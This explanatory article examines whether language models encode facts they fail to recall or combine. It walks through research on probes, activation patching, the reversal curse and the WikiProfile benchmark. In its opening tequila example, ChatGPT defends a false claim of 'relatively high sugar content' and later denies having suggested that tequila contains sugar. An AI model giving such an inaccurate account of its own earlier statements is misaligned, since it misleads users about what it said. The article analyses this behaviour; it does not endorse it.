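# Whether language models know facts that they fail to apply

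## The tequila example and the basic terms

A large language model, such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer questions about chemistry, geography or law from its training alone, without documents or search. Its parametric knowledge is what it can produce in this way.

Parametric knowledge is patchy. A model can state two facts correctly and still get a question wrong that needs both. Several faults could produce the same wrong answer. Training may never have stored one of the facts, or the wording of the question may not have prompted the model to recall it. The network may also have failed to combine the two facts, or failed to resolve an apparent conflict between them. Researchers have built experiments to tell these faults apart, and they disagree about whether a system with such gaps "knows"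 the facts at all.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. Large models have billions of them. During training the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then nudges the weights so that the token which really did come next would have had a higher probability. Over the whole body of text, training tries to make this sum small:

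$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $x_t$ the token at position $t$. The true next token adds about 0.01 to the sum if the network assigned it a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if the network assigned it a probability of 0.01.

The formula contains no term for truth or consistency. The network learns facts as a by-product, because predicting "agave" after "tequila comes from the blue" lowers its loss. If bar guides call tequila sweet and nutrition pages list its sugar content as zero, the network lowers its loss by reproducing each statement in the kind of text where it appears. Connecting the two statements lowers the loss further only where the connection helps predict other text.

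Nearly all current language models process text in layers, often several dozen. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer adds an update to that list, using information from earlier tokens and from the list itself. The numbers at each layer as the network processes a text are called its activations. They differ for every text, while the weights stay the same once training is over. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute probabilities for the next token. The program then picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

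A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before producing each token. Suppose it is asked which city is the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To answer "Austin" straight away, it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin within that limit. Combining facts inside the network like this, without writing out intermediate steps, is called latent reasoning. In a chain of thought, the model instead writes its intermediate reasoning as text before its answer. Once it has written "Dallas is in Texas", that text is part of the input, and the next pass through the layers can start from there.

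A model's mistakes also become part of its input. A false sentence early in a conversation changes the probabilities of everything after it, and a continuation that fits the false sentence may become more likely than one that corrects it.

Chatbots go through further training after this. For ChatGPT, OpenAI used human feedback. People ranked possible replies, and the training made the kinds they preferred more probable. This shapes tone and willingness to answer, and can do so without adding or removing any facts.

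### The conversation about tequila

On the day of the release, a user asked ChatGPT for a good drink with beets in it. ChatGPT suggested a beet margarita with half a cup of tequila, plus lime juice, honey and ice. The user wanted something without alcohol. ChatGPT replied that one could simply omit the tequila, but its new recipe replaced it with half a cup of orange juice. When the user asked why orange juice was a good alternative, ChatGPT said it "provides a similar level of sweetness and acidity".

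This seemed wrong to the user, who asked whether tequila is sweet. ChatGPT answered that it is "not typically considered to be a sweet beverage", though some people may describe it as slightly sweet. When the user pointed to the earlier sentence, ChatGPT maintained both that orange juice and tequila each add some sweetness to a drink and that tequila is not a sweet drink. In its next reply, ChatGPT said that tequila can add sweetness because, compared to other types of alcohol, it has "a relatively high sugar content" and little alcohol.

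The user objected that tequila has no sugar. ChatGPT agreed and explained that the agave plant contains a sugar called inulin, which is converted into alcohol during production. In the next sentence of the same reply, it repeated that tequila has a relatively high sugar content, this time attributing this to more water and flavour compounds. When the user asked whether the sweetness came from something other than sugar, ChatGPT said it came from flavour compounds from the agave. The user then quoted the phrase about sugar content back, and ChatGPT replied, "I was not suggesting that tequila contains sugar."

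The model in this conversation belonged to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI replaced it long ago, so the transcript is not evidence about current systems. It is still a useful example because people who read it closely disagreed about what had failed.

One reader found the exchange fairly normal, pointing out that people who describe spirits do call tequila sweet without meaning that it is sweet like orange juice or cola. In this reader's view, the model knew that tequila is sweet and that most of the sugar had turned into alcohol, but "may not know how to reconcile these facts".

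The user thought this was far too generous and objected to the word "may". In the user's view, the model did not know how to reconcile the statements, made something up, and pretended that it made sense. The user later conceded that a drink can add sweetness without being sweet. But the complaint about sugar content stood, because ChatGPT had claimed a high sugar content and then denied ever meaning that there was sugar.

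A third reader doubted that the model knew the second fact, that no sugar is left by the end of production. The model clearly associated tequila with sugar, through agave. But concluding that all the sugar is gone takes a complex inference, and the model might never have seen that conclusion stated in text. It might have reached it if prompted to reason step by step. If this reader was right, the model had nothing to reconcile when it first called tequila sweet, because it had not yet inferred the second fact.

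### What happens to the sugar

The first reader's account holds only if both statements are true, and for most tequila they are. *Official Mexican Standard NOM-006-SCFI-2012* (2012), from Mexico's Ministry of the Economy, defines each stage of production. The heart of the blue agave contains complex carbohydrates, mainly inulin. Heat, enzymes or chemicals break these down into simple sugars, a step that ChatGPT's explanation left out. Fermentation then turns the sugars into ethyl alcohol and carbon dioxide.

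Distillation separates the alcohol from any sugar the yeast leaves. The distiller heats the liquid and condenses the vapour. Alcohol evaporates before water does, and substances that do not evaporate, including sugar, stay in the still. Popular accounts tend to treat the two steps as one. Oyalowo (2025) writes in *Which alcohol is the 'healthiest'?* that sugars turn into ethanol during fermentation and distillation, but under the ministry's definitions all of the conversion happens during fermentation, and distillation only separates the alcohol.

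The same standard limits dry extract, the solid residue left after the liquid evaporates, to 0.30 grams per litre in plain silver tequila. Any remaining sugar would be part of that residue, so the half cup of tequila in the beet margarita (about 0.12 litres) could contain at most 0.04 grams of sugar.

That is as good as none, but the rule has exceptions. Producers of gold and aged tequilas may soften the flavour with additives that include sugar syrup, up to 1% of the total weight. Where a producer adds sweeteners or flavourings, the limit rises to 75 grams of sugars per litre, and the same half cup could then contain 9 grams. The user's flat statement that tequila has no sugar is therefore right about unsweetened tequila and wrong about some bottles that the 2012 rules allow. (The user's figure for alcohol, 50 to 51%, was also too definite. The permitted range is 35 to 55%.)

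People call a sugarless spirit sweet partly because they use the word for smells. Sweetness is by definition a taste, but *See, Feel, Taste* notes that "sweet" is one of the most common descriptions of odours. The habit seems to come from experience. People encounter vanilla and caramel mostly in sugary food, and the smell alone later makes things seem sweeter. *Individual Differences in Sweetness Ratings and Cross-Modal Aroma-Taste Interactions* describes an experiment in which tasters gave higher sweetness ratings to samples with such aromas, although aromas have no taste. Upbringing also matters. *The Role of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Sensory Factors in Sweetness Perception* cites a study in which vanilla raised perceived sweetness more for French than for Vietnamese participants, while lemon raised it more for the Vietnamese participants.

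Tequila contains aromas of the relevant kind. In *The impact of maturation on concentrations of key odour active compounds*, González-Robles and Cook (2016) separated the aroma compounds of one brand and had panellists sniff them at increasing dilutions. The panellists could still smell β-damascenone, which is fruity, at a dilution of 1 to 6,561 in both the unaged and the aged version. They detected vanillin, the main aroma compound of vanilla, only in the version aged for 29 months in oak. Vanillin may not require aging, however, since Huang and Cadwallader examined 15 silver tequilas in *Comprehensive Aroma Characterization of Silver (Blanco) Tequila* and found it among the main contributors to their aroma. Alcohol itself probably contributes too, since people perceive it as both sweet and bitter, according to *Bitter and Sweet Diets Alter Taste Response and Alcohol Consumption Behavior*.

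The aroma measurements come from tequila, but the sweetness ratings come from other foods and drinks, so the claim that tasters notice these compounds is a plausible inference. The user's tequila-drinking friends, however, insisted that tequila does not taste sweet at all.

The missing third fact is that a drink can have a sweet flavour note without containing sugar. This makes "tequila is sweet" consistent with "the sugar in tequila has become alcohol". It does not justify the comparison with orange juice or the claim of "relatively high sugar content", which was false of ordinary tequila and which ChatGPT should have withdrawn. ChatGPT had itself supplied the third fact when it attributed the sweetness to flavour compounds. The conversation by then contained every fact needed for a good answer, but ChatGPT still defended the false claim in its next reply.

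### Four achievements, and a test for each

A model that handled the tequila question well would have managed four separate things.

1. Encoding. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in a context like the one in which it learned it. The test is to supply the start of a typical sentence, such as "During fermentation, yeast turns the sugars of the agave into", and see whether the model continues it correctly.

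2. Recall, which means producing an encoded fact in answer to a question that does not contain it. Here the test is a direct question in a fresh conversation ("How much sugar is there in unsweetened silver tequila?"), in several wordings. Recognition asks for less: the model only has to pick the correct fact out of several offered answers. If a model fails at recall but picks the right option far more often than chance would allow, it has probably encoded the fact and cannot get at it.

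3. Combination. The usual test is a two-hop question, one whose answer needs two facts chained together, like the question about Dallas. The unstated middle item, Texas, is the bridge entity. A wrong answer tells little unless the model has both single facts, so experimenters ask for those separately and then compute the compositionality gap: the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows both single facts. Suppose a model knows both facts for 80 questions out of 100 and answers 48 of those 80 correctly. The gap is 32 out of 80, or 40%. The other 20 questions do not count.

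4. Reconciliation: noticing that two accepted statements seem to conflict, and finding the distinction or further fact that resolves it. A test would present "tasters call tequila sweet" together with "unsweetened tequila has practically no sugar" and ask whether both can be true, and how. It also needs pairs that really do conflict. Otherwise a model that explains away every contradiction would get full marks, and explaining away is exactly what ChatGPT did with the sugar content.

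Each item on the list roughly depends on the ones above it. A model cannot recall a fact it never encoded, and it cannot combine facts from memory unless it can recall them. Success at an earlier item does not guarantee success at a later one.

We can't tell from the transcript which of the four failed in November 2022. ChatGPT's reply that tequila contains no sugar looks like recall, but the user had just said the same thing, so ChatGPT may only have been agreeing. The detail about inulin is better evidence of recall, because the user had not mentioned it. But ChatGPT mentioned it only after the user objected, and nobody tested whether a neutral question would have brought it up earlier.

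A refusal or a wrong answer also does not show that a fact is missing. In the same conversation, ChatGPT declined to compare the acidity of tequila and orange juice, saying it had no access to information about the pH of substances. Another person got a similar disclaimer about bees, then asked how many times a minute a bee's wings flap and got a good answer. Disclaimers like these seem to come from the later training and are weak evidence of what the weights contain.

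Chance also affects how a conversation goes. One reader of the transcript tried for some time to get ChatGPT to agree that plasma is the most common state of matter in the universe. After one reply, no argument worked. The reader had ChatGPT regenerate that reply, and was then able to persuade it. The model's weights were the same both times, but the text it had to continue was different. The tequila conversation is also a single sample, and each reply in it had to follow on from the sentence about "a similar level of sweetness". To separate the four achievements, an experimenter would have to ask about each fact alone, many times and in fresh conversations, before asking anything that needs both.

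### Looking inside the network

Some of the possible faults differ in what happens inside the network between question and answer. Even careful questioning yields only text, so researchers examine the activations to see these differences. This requires access to the network itself. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 only as a service, so the readers who argued about the tequila transcript could not have checked their theories this way.

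The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose the question is whether the network represents that a drink is free of sugar. The researcher runs it on sentences about many drinks, records the activations $h$ at some layer, and labels each drink as sugary or sugar-free. The probe then learns a set of numbers $w$ and $b$ such that

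$$p(\text{sugar-free}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out near 1 for the sugar-free drinks and near 0 for the others, where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The test is on drinks that played no part in training the probe. If the probe does well on those, the activations carry information that distinguishes the two groups.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the probe may have detected something correlated with sugar content, such as whether the drink is a spirit. Information can also be present in the activations without affecting the answer.

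Activation patching addresses this second problem by copying activations from one place or run into another to test what they cause. For example, a researcher might run the model on "Tequila comes from a plant called" and on "Rum comes from a plant called", and save the activations of both runs. The researcher then repeats the rum run, but overwrites the activations at one layer and one token with those from the tequila run. If the answer moves from sugarcane towards agave, the copied activations carried information that the rest of the network uses.

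Researchers can measure the shift as a fraction of the gap between the two runs. If the model gives "agave" a probability of 0.90 in the tequila run and 0.01 in the rum run, and the patch raises the second figure to 0.60, the shift covers (0.60 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 66%, of the gap. Researchers can repeat this for every layer and token to map where in the network the information has its effect.

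Patching can create a mixture of activations that would never occur in normal use, and the network's behaviour in that state may not reflect how it ordinarily works. If a patch doesn't change the output, the patched activations may still carry the relevant information, because the network may also carry it along a second route that the patch left alone.

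## How a fact is stored, and why recall depends on the question

A language model computes each answer from its weights and the words in its prompt, rather than looking the fact up in a single entry as a database does. It can therefore state a fact in answer to one question and miss it in answer to another. Researchers have looked for the reason inside the network, in its training text, and in the form of the question.

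### From the subject to the answer

Each layer's update has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the numbers at each token separately. The usual account of how these parts recall a fact goes back to two papers: *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, and *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) by Mor Geva and colleagues.

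Take the sentence "Tequila comes from a plant called", which should continue with "agave". On this account, the network gets there in three steps.

1. In the early and middle layers, the feed-forward networks enrich the subject. They add information about tequila to the activations at the word "tequila": that it is a spirit, that it is Mexican, that it comes from agave. In this sentence the subject comes first, and a token receives information only from tokens before it. The network therefore has to add a broad set of attributes, because nothing at that token indicates which one the sentence will need.
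2. Attention carries the relation, "comes from a plant called", to the last token.
3. In later layers, attention at the last token extracts from the enriched subject the attribute that fits the relation, and "agave" becomes the most probable continuation.

Meng and colleagues added random noise to the activations at the subject, so that the model no longer produced the correct answer. They then restored the original activations one layer and one token at a time, a form of activation patching. Restoring them had the largest effect at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the feed-forward networks accounted for most of the effect, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Geva and colleagues instead blocked attention between chosen tokens at chosen layers. They found that information about the relation reached the prompt's last token before information about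 the subject did.

Meng and colleagues also changed individual facts by editing feed-forward weights in the middle layers, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. However, a layer can pass a fact along without storing it. Peter Hase and colleagues weakened the argument in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which found that the patching results were almost useless for choosing which layer to edit, and that editing other layers could work as well or better.

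The three steps also assume something about training. The network can only enrich "tequila" with "agave" if its weights connect the two directly.

### Memorised text that no question reaches

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested when training creates such a connection by checking whether a model can answer questions about facts that appeared in its training data only as running text. Tests on models trained on internet text can't settle this, because the training data may have included the same question or one much like it. So Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography stating their birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work.

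The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies. Then they trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and asked them the same kinds of question about the other half.

With one biography per person, the models memorised the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the start of a fact, they predicted the fact's first token more than 99% of the time. But they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half of the people. Most of the correct answers were birth dates, which always directly followed the name in the biographies. The models got 33% of those right. A larger model with 682 million weights also failed after going through the biographies 1,350 times, as did models trained with every other setting that Allen-Zhu and Li tried for the second round of training.

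They then changed the biographies and left the facts as they were.

| Biographies for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different random orders | 70% |
| Five, reworded and in random order | 96.6% |

To see what the extra biographies had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li fed biographies to the trained models and used probes to try to read each person's employer from the activations at several points in the text. In the models that had seen one fixed biography per person, the probe was right about 2% of the time, roughly the rate of guessing, until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The weights had tied the employer to everything before it in the biography. In effect, such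 a model had learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works at Meta, and a question that contains only the person's name supplies none of those details.

When the model had trained on five varied biographies, the probe could read all six facts from the first point onwards, before the text had mentioned any of them. Allen-Zhu and Li also ran a probe on the name alone, and its accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on the questions.

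By the definitions used here, the models in the first row of the table encode a person's employer but cannot recall it. Rewording the question would not help, because any fair question must start from the person's name.

Large chatbots are unlikely to fail this badly. In the same experiments, when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions and answers into the original training instead of adding them afterwards, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% even with one biography per person. When they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy for people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The models apparently learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names, and did the same for everyone else. Chatbots likewise train on text about many well-covered subjects. But adding general text from Wikipedia and books in place of the celebrities did not help. The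 models were also tiny by current standards, and nearly all the invented facts were independent of one another, whereas real facts often support each other.

### Sorting facts into five profiles

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), at Google and the Technion, tried to measure how often 13 models from Google and OpenAI encode a real fact but fail to recall it. In the title of their paper, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, an empty shelf is a fact that the model never encoded, and a lost key is one that it encoded but cannot recall. They worked only from the models' answers, because the companies do not publish the weights of their strongest models and researchers still disagree about whether measurements of activations reliably show what a model has encoded.

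Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact links two things, a subject that the article mentions first and an object that it mentions later. One article reports that three former members of the group Friends Again formed the band Love and Money along with the bassist Bobby Paterson. For this fact, as for every other, the benchmark has ten prompts:

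- Two test encoding. One is the article's own text, cut off just before "Bobby Paterson", for the model to continue. The other is the same text with a question at the end.
- Four are questions without the article. Two ask for the bassist, one in wording close to the article's and one in everyday wording. The other two are reverse questions, which name Paterson and ask for the band.
- Four are multiple-choice versions of those questions, which test recognition.

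Each model answered every prompt eight times with thinking switched on and eight times with it off, about 4.5 million answers in all. "Thinking" here means any intermediate text before the answer. Some of the models had special training to produce it, and for the others the researchers asked for a chain of thought. The grade of a prompt $q$ is the share of correct answers among those that were clearly right or wrong:

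$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

where $c_q$ counts the correct answers and $i_q$ the incorrect ones. A model encodes a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding prompts, with thinking off. It knows the fact, in the study's sense, if it scores above 0.5 on all four open questions. Combining the two tests gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

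| Profile | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure: neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Recall failure: encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Recall with thinking: encoded, and known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Direct recall: encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
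| Inference without encoding: not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, both released in 2025, encode 95 to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro fails to recall 26% of all the facts and GPT-5 fails to recall 34%. Even with thinking, they fail to recall 11 to 12%. For Gemini 3 Pro, recall failures outnumber encoding failures by almost seven to one.

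Calderon and colleagues conclude from the Gemma models that making a model larger improves what it stores but not necessarily what it can recall. Their figures allow a more hopeful reading, because the share of encoded facts that a model fails to recall falls from 91% in the smallest Gemma model (1 billion weights) to 41% in the largest (27 billion). Recall failures do rise as a share of all facts, from 13% to about 32%, but the smallest model encodes few facts that it could fail to recall.

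The size of the gap also depends on how strict the definition is. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes one of two prompts, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four questions. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would pass all four only 72% of the time (0.92⁴). GPT-5 directly recalls about 65% of the facts it encodes if it has to pass all four questions, and 82.9% if only the two questions in the article's direction count. So roughly half of its shortfall appears only because the study also asks about each fact in the reverse direction. The other half, about one encoded fact in six, comes from failures on questions in the article's direction.

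Another weakness is that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the questions and graded the answers. The researchers had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 4,160 answers, and the two graders agreed on 98.2%. They also took 50 facts on which three out of four leading models had failed, checked them by hand, and found errors in three of the 50. Bad questions therefore account for some of the apparent failures, but probably few.

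### Whether the encoding test gives the answer away

The passages in the encoding test are about 100 words long and contain many cues. The passage about the band Love and Money gives its name, its home city, the year it formed and the names of the other three members. A model might predict the bassist's name from these cues without having learned the fact.

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, their summary of the study for Google, Calderon and Yona (2026) explain that they use the cues deliberately, to prime the model and show whether it has encoded the fact. To guard against guessing, the researchers ended each passage before the answer appeared. While building the benchmark, they also had a language model discard answers that a reader could guess from the passage, as well as passages that allowed more than one correct continuation. They kept thinking off during the encoding test so that a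 model could not work out the answer in writing.

Gemma 3 1B's result supports them. Given the same passages and cues, it passed the encoding test on only 14.3% of the facts. If the passages gave the answers away, even a small model should have done better. However, a larger model is also better at guessing. A cleaner control would measure how often a model correctly completes similar passages about events that happened after its training ended. Calderon and colleagues rely on their filters instead, so the 95 to 98% may be somewhat too high.

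A model may also have stored the fact only as part of the passage. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, when trained on one biography per person, would have passed a completion test for nearly every fact while failing nearly every question. A fact that counts as encoded under this test may therefore have no connection to its subject that a question could use. This can't fully explain the failures of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, because thinking lets them recover more than half of the facts that they fail to recall directly.

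A question is a strong cue for recall. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) removed that cue by asking 20 models to state what they knew about a subject, without asking for anything in particular, and compared their statements with facts from Wikipedia and other web pages. GPT-5.4 stated 26.4% of the reference facts, and no model stated more than 35%. These figures do not measure recall as defined here, because the study did not check whether the models had encoded the missing facts, and a model that stopped after a few dozen statements might have been able to state more. What a model states in response to such an open request should not be treated as all it can recall about the subject.

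### Rare facts and reverse questions

WikiProfile suggests that the strongest language models do badly on obscure facts mainly because they fail to recall facts they have stored, although researchers have usually blamed limited storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encodes 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a difference of 5 points. It directly recalls 63.3% of the obscure facts it encodes and 84.6% of the popular ones it encodes, a difference of 21 points. Limited storage still explains the results for the small Gemma models, which encode far fewer of the obscure facts.

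Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment suggests a plausible reason. A famous fact appears on many pages, in many wordings and orders, while an obscure one may appear only on a single page and a few copies of it. The obscure fact would then be like a fact about a person with one biography in the experiment. This is only a conjecture about WikiProfile, because nobody outside the companies knows how often each fact occurred in the training data, and page visits are a rough substitute.

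Recall also depends on the order in which a sentence mentions two things. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer a question that gives B and asks for A. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. A model may be able to say where Oasis first played but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

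The training formula helps explain this. The sentence "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" trains the network to raise the probability of "Boardwalk" after "Oasis", but not the probability of "Oasis" after "Boardwalk". In terms of the three steps above, the weights may enrich "Oasis" with "Boardwalk" without ever enriching "Boardwalk" with "Oasis". The result surprised people because a person who learns the sentence learns both directions at once, or nearly so.

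WikiProfile shows a milder form of the same asymmetry in newer models. GPT-5 directly recalls 82.9% of the facts it encodes when the question runs in the article's direction and 74% when it runs the other way. All but one of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. In the multiple-choice versions, however, nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

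The first half of that inference is open to doubt. The multiple-choice version of the question about Bobby Paterson offers four bands, including the correct one, Love and Money. A model could start from each band in turn, follow the association in the direction the article states it, and pick the band that leads to Paterson. It would then get the right answer without any link from Paterson to the band. The multiple-choice result therefore shows that the model has the fact and can use it when the question includes the band, but not that the weights contain the reverse association.

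The two studies also covered different situations. Berglund and colleagues studied models that had learned a statement in only one direction. The facts in WikiProfile come from Wikipedia, and other web pages may well state many of them in reverse, so a model that recognises such a fact in reverse may simply have read it that way. The 2026 results therefore show that leading models usually have the facts that they miss in reverse questions, but they don't show what a model learns from a statement it has seen in only one direction.

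### What thinking recovers

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the obscure pages and 11.3 for the popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2.

This seems odd at first, because these questions, such as who played bass in Love and Money, need no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations.

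The first is luck, since thinking may only make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight attempts is more likely to be right. In that case, models should give the correct answer less consistently across the eight attempts, but the models with special training in thinking gave it more consistently. Luck may be the right explanation for most of the Gemma models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, because they were more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to be right every time.

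Another possibility is that the models deduce the fact from other facts. They might remember that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk, and infer that Oasis played there too. If so, thinking should also help with facts that a model has not encoded. But models with special training in thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts that they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is imperfect, because a model that lacks a fact is also likely to lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

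The remaining explanation, which they prefer, is that thinking helps a model retrieve a fact it already has. Thinking might do this by providing extra computation or through cues the model generates for itself.

The study counts a fact as known if the model passes with or without thinking, and models that think first fail to recall some facts they can recall directly. The figures are therefore closer to a model's best possible performance than to what a user would see. The models with special training also differ from the others in size and in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the training makes thinking work.

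### One fact in six formats

Wording mattered little in WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to the article's wording with everyday versions, and found no significant difference in any. The tests compared overall success rates, so they would miss facts that a model gets right in only one wording, if these balanced out between the two. Success seems to depend more on what the model has to do with the fact.

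Elhelo, Globerson and Geva studied this directly in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026). They wrote each simple fact, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays, in six formats: a plain sentence to continue, a sentence with a blank, an open question, a multiple-choice question, a multiple-choice question that asks for the wrong option, and a statement to judge true or false.

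If all six formats draw on a single store, a fact that enters the store should become available in all of them at about the same time. To check this, the researchers needed to watch a model learn. They used two models of the OLMo 3 family, with 7 and 32 billion weights, because the developers have published copies saved at many points during training. They tested 230 facts on 105 saved copies of the smaller model, and slightly more facts on 102 copies of the larger one. Their prediction was

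$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar{t}),\ E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $f$ is a fact and $t$ is a format.
- $E(f,t)$ is the first saved step of training at which the model reliably gives the fact in that format. "Reliably" means that the first token of the correct answer has an average probability above 0.6 over ten wordings, after a correction for guessing.
- $E(f,\bar{t})$ is the first step at which the model reliably gives the fact in any other format. The bar over $t$ means "all formats except $t$".
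- $E(\cdot,t)$ is the first step at which the model can handle the format at all, which the researchers set at 25% of the facts.

Once the model has learned the fact in one format and has learned to handle a second, it should give the fact in the second format too.

Take the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and let $t$ be the multiple-choice format. The smaller model learned to handle open questions at about step 85,000 and multiple-choice questions at about step 99,000. Suppose that it first answered "Paris" reliably to an open question at step 85,000, and in no other format before that. (The steps for the formats are real, but the ones for this fact are made up.) Then $E(f,\bar{t})$ is 85,000 and $E(\cdot,t)$ is 99,000. The larger is 99,000, so if there is a single store, the model should reliably pick Paris from a list of options by that step. If it first does so at step 127,000,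 the fact violates the prediction.

Suppose instead that the model reliably picks Paris from the options at step 99,000 but cannot answer the open question until step 400,000. If $t$ is the open question, the two quantities on the right are 99,000 and 85,000. The fact should have been available by step 99,000, so this is also a violation.

The prediction failed in 47.9% of 1,031 fact-format combinations for the smaller model and in 50.3% of 1,074 for the larger model. Elhelo and colleagues left out combinations that could not test the prediction, such as those where the fact appeared in the format $t$ before any other.

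Some violations are weaker evidence than others against the idea of a single store. Picking an option is easier than producing an answer, so a weakly stored fact might be enough only for picking. The second version of the Paris example would then be expected. The data partly fit this explanation. Leaving aside true-or-false statements, which the model learned to handle very late, a fact that first appeared in a format that involves choosing appeared on time in the other formats in only 3 to 42% of cases. For facts that first appeared in a format that involves producing the answer, the figure was 40 to 90%. The plain sentence to continue had the most violations of the six formats, but the test counts only "Paris" as correct, and "The capital city of France is" can also continue with "a" or "one of". The difference in difficulty between choosing and producing cannot explain why facts often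 failed to carry over even from one producing format to another.

A second test by the same researchers allows for some formats being harder than others. They assumed that the logarithm of the probability of a correct answer is the sum of two numbers, one for how well the model has learned the fact and one for how hard the format is. If so, the facts would rank in the same order of difficulty in every format. The assumption failed at every saved point in training. In the final version of the smaller model, 23% of the variation in the results came from particular pairings of fact and format, which the two numbers cannot explain. This is evidence against a simple single store, but not proof, because the assumption can also fail when some formats reach their maximum probability sooner than others.

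The researchers then looked for the separate stores inside four models from the older OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. They searched for small sets of components that matter for one fact in one format. The components were individual units of the feed-forward networks and attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention. The search favoured sets whose removal ruined the model's answer for that fact in that format, and whose activations restored the answer when copied from a normal run into a run with the subject blanked out. It also favoured sets for which neither intervention affected the same fact in other formats or other facts in the same format.

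Researchers found such sets in the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights. For facts about countries' official languages, removing a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89%, depending on the format, and changed accuracy on everything else by at most 8%. When the subject was blanked out, copying the set's activations back restored 69 to 102% of the lost accuracy. The researchers had required sets for different formats not to share components, but the sets hardly overlapped even without that requirement.

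Elhelo and colleagues take this to mean that a model encodes the same fact separately for different formats. The evidence clearly rules out a database-like store, in which one entry serves every query whatever its format. But the model could still store the fact in one place and have separate routes for retrieving it. Suppose the network stored "France, capital, Paris" once and passed it to the output along one path for open questions and another for multiple choice. Cutting a path would then damage one format and spare the other, and copying activations would restore the answer if the copied components merely carried "Paris" to the output. Because the search favored sets of components that affect a single format, it would tend to find the paths and miss the store. The damage was also far from complete in some formats, so other components must have contributed.

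The researchers acknowledge that they did not count how many sets of components encode each fact, within a format or across formats. They also tested only well-known facts that the models could give in every format, so the sets provide little evidence about the obscure facts that were hardest to recall in WikiProfile.

Their last experiment tested chain of thought. Using facts about which country a landmark is in, they removed the components for one format from a Gemma 2 model and tested the model in that same format. Accuracy fell by 20 to 72% when the model had to answer directly, but by only 12 to 30% when it could reason in writing first. They then removed the components for a different format instead, choosing whichever one did the most damage. Direct answers lost at most 8%, while answers with written reasoning lost 11 to 31%. These results would be expected if written reasoning uses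 the components of several formats. Given a multiple-choice question, a model can first write "The landmark is in Egypt", as it would in the completion format, and then look for Egypt among the options. Part of the second result could also be due to length, since a longer answer gives any damage to the network more chances to cause a mistake.

The format matters for anyone who checks which facts a model knows before testing how well it combines them. Elhelo and colleagues also found separate sets of components for a fact when it served as one step of a two-hop question. A model can therefore pass a check on each fact and still lack one of them in the form the longer question needs.

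## Information inside the model that does not reach its answer

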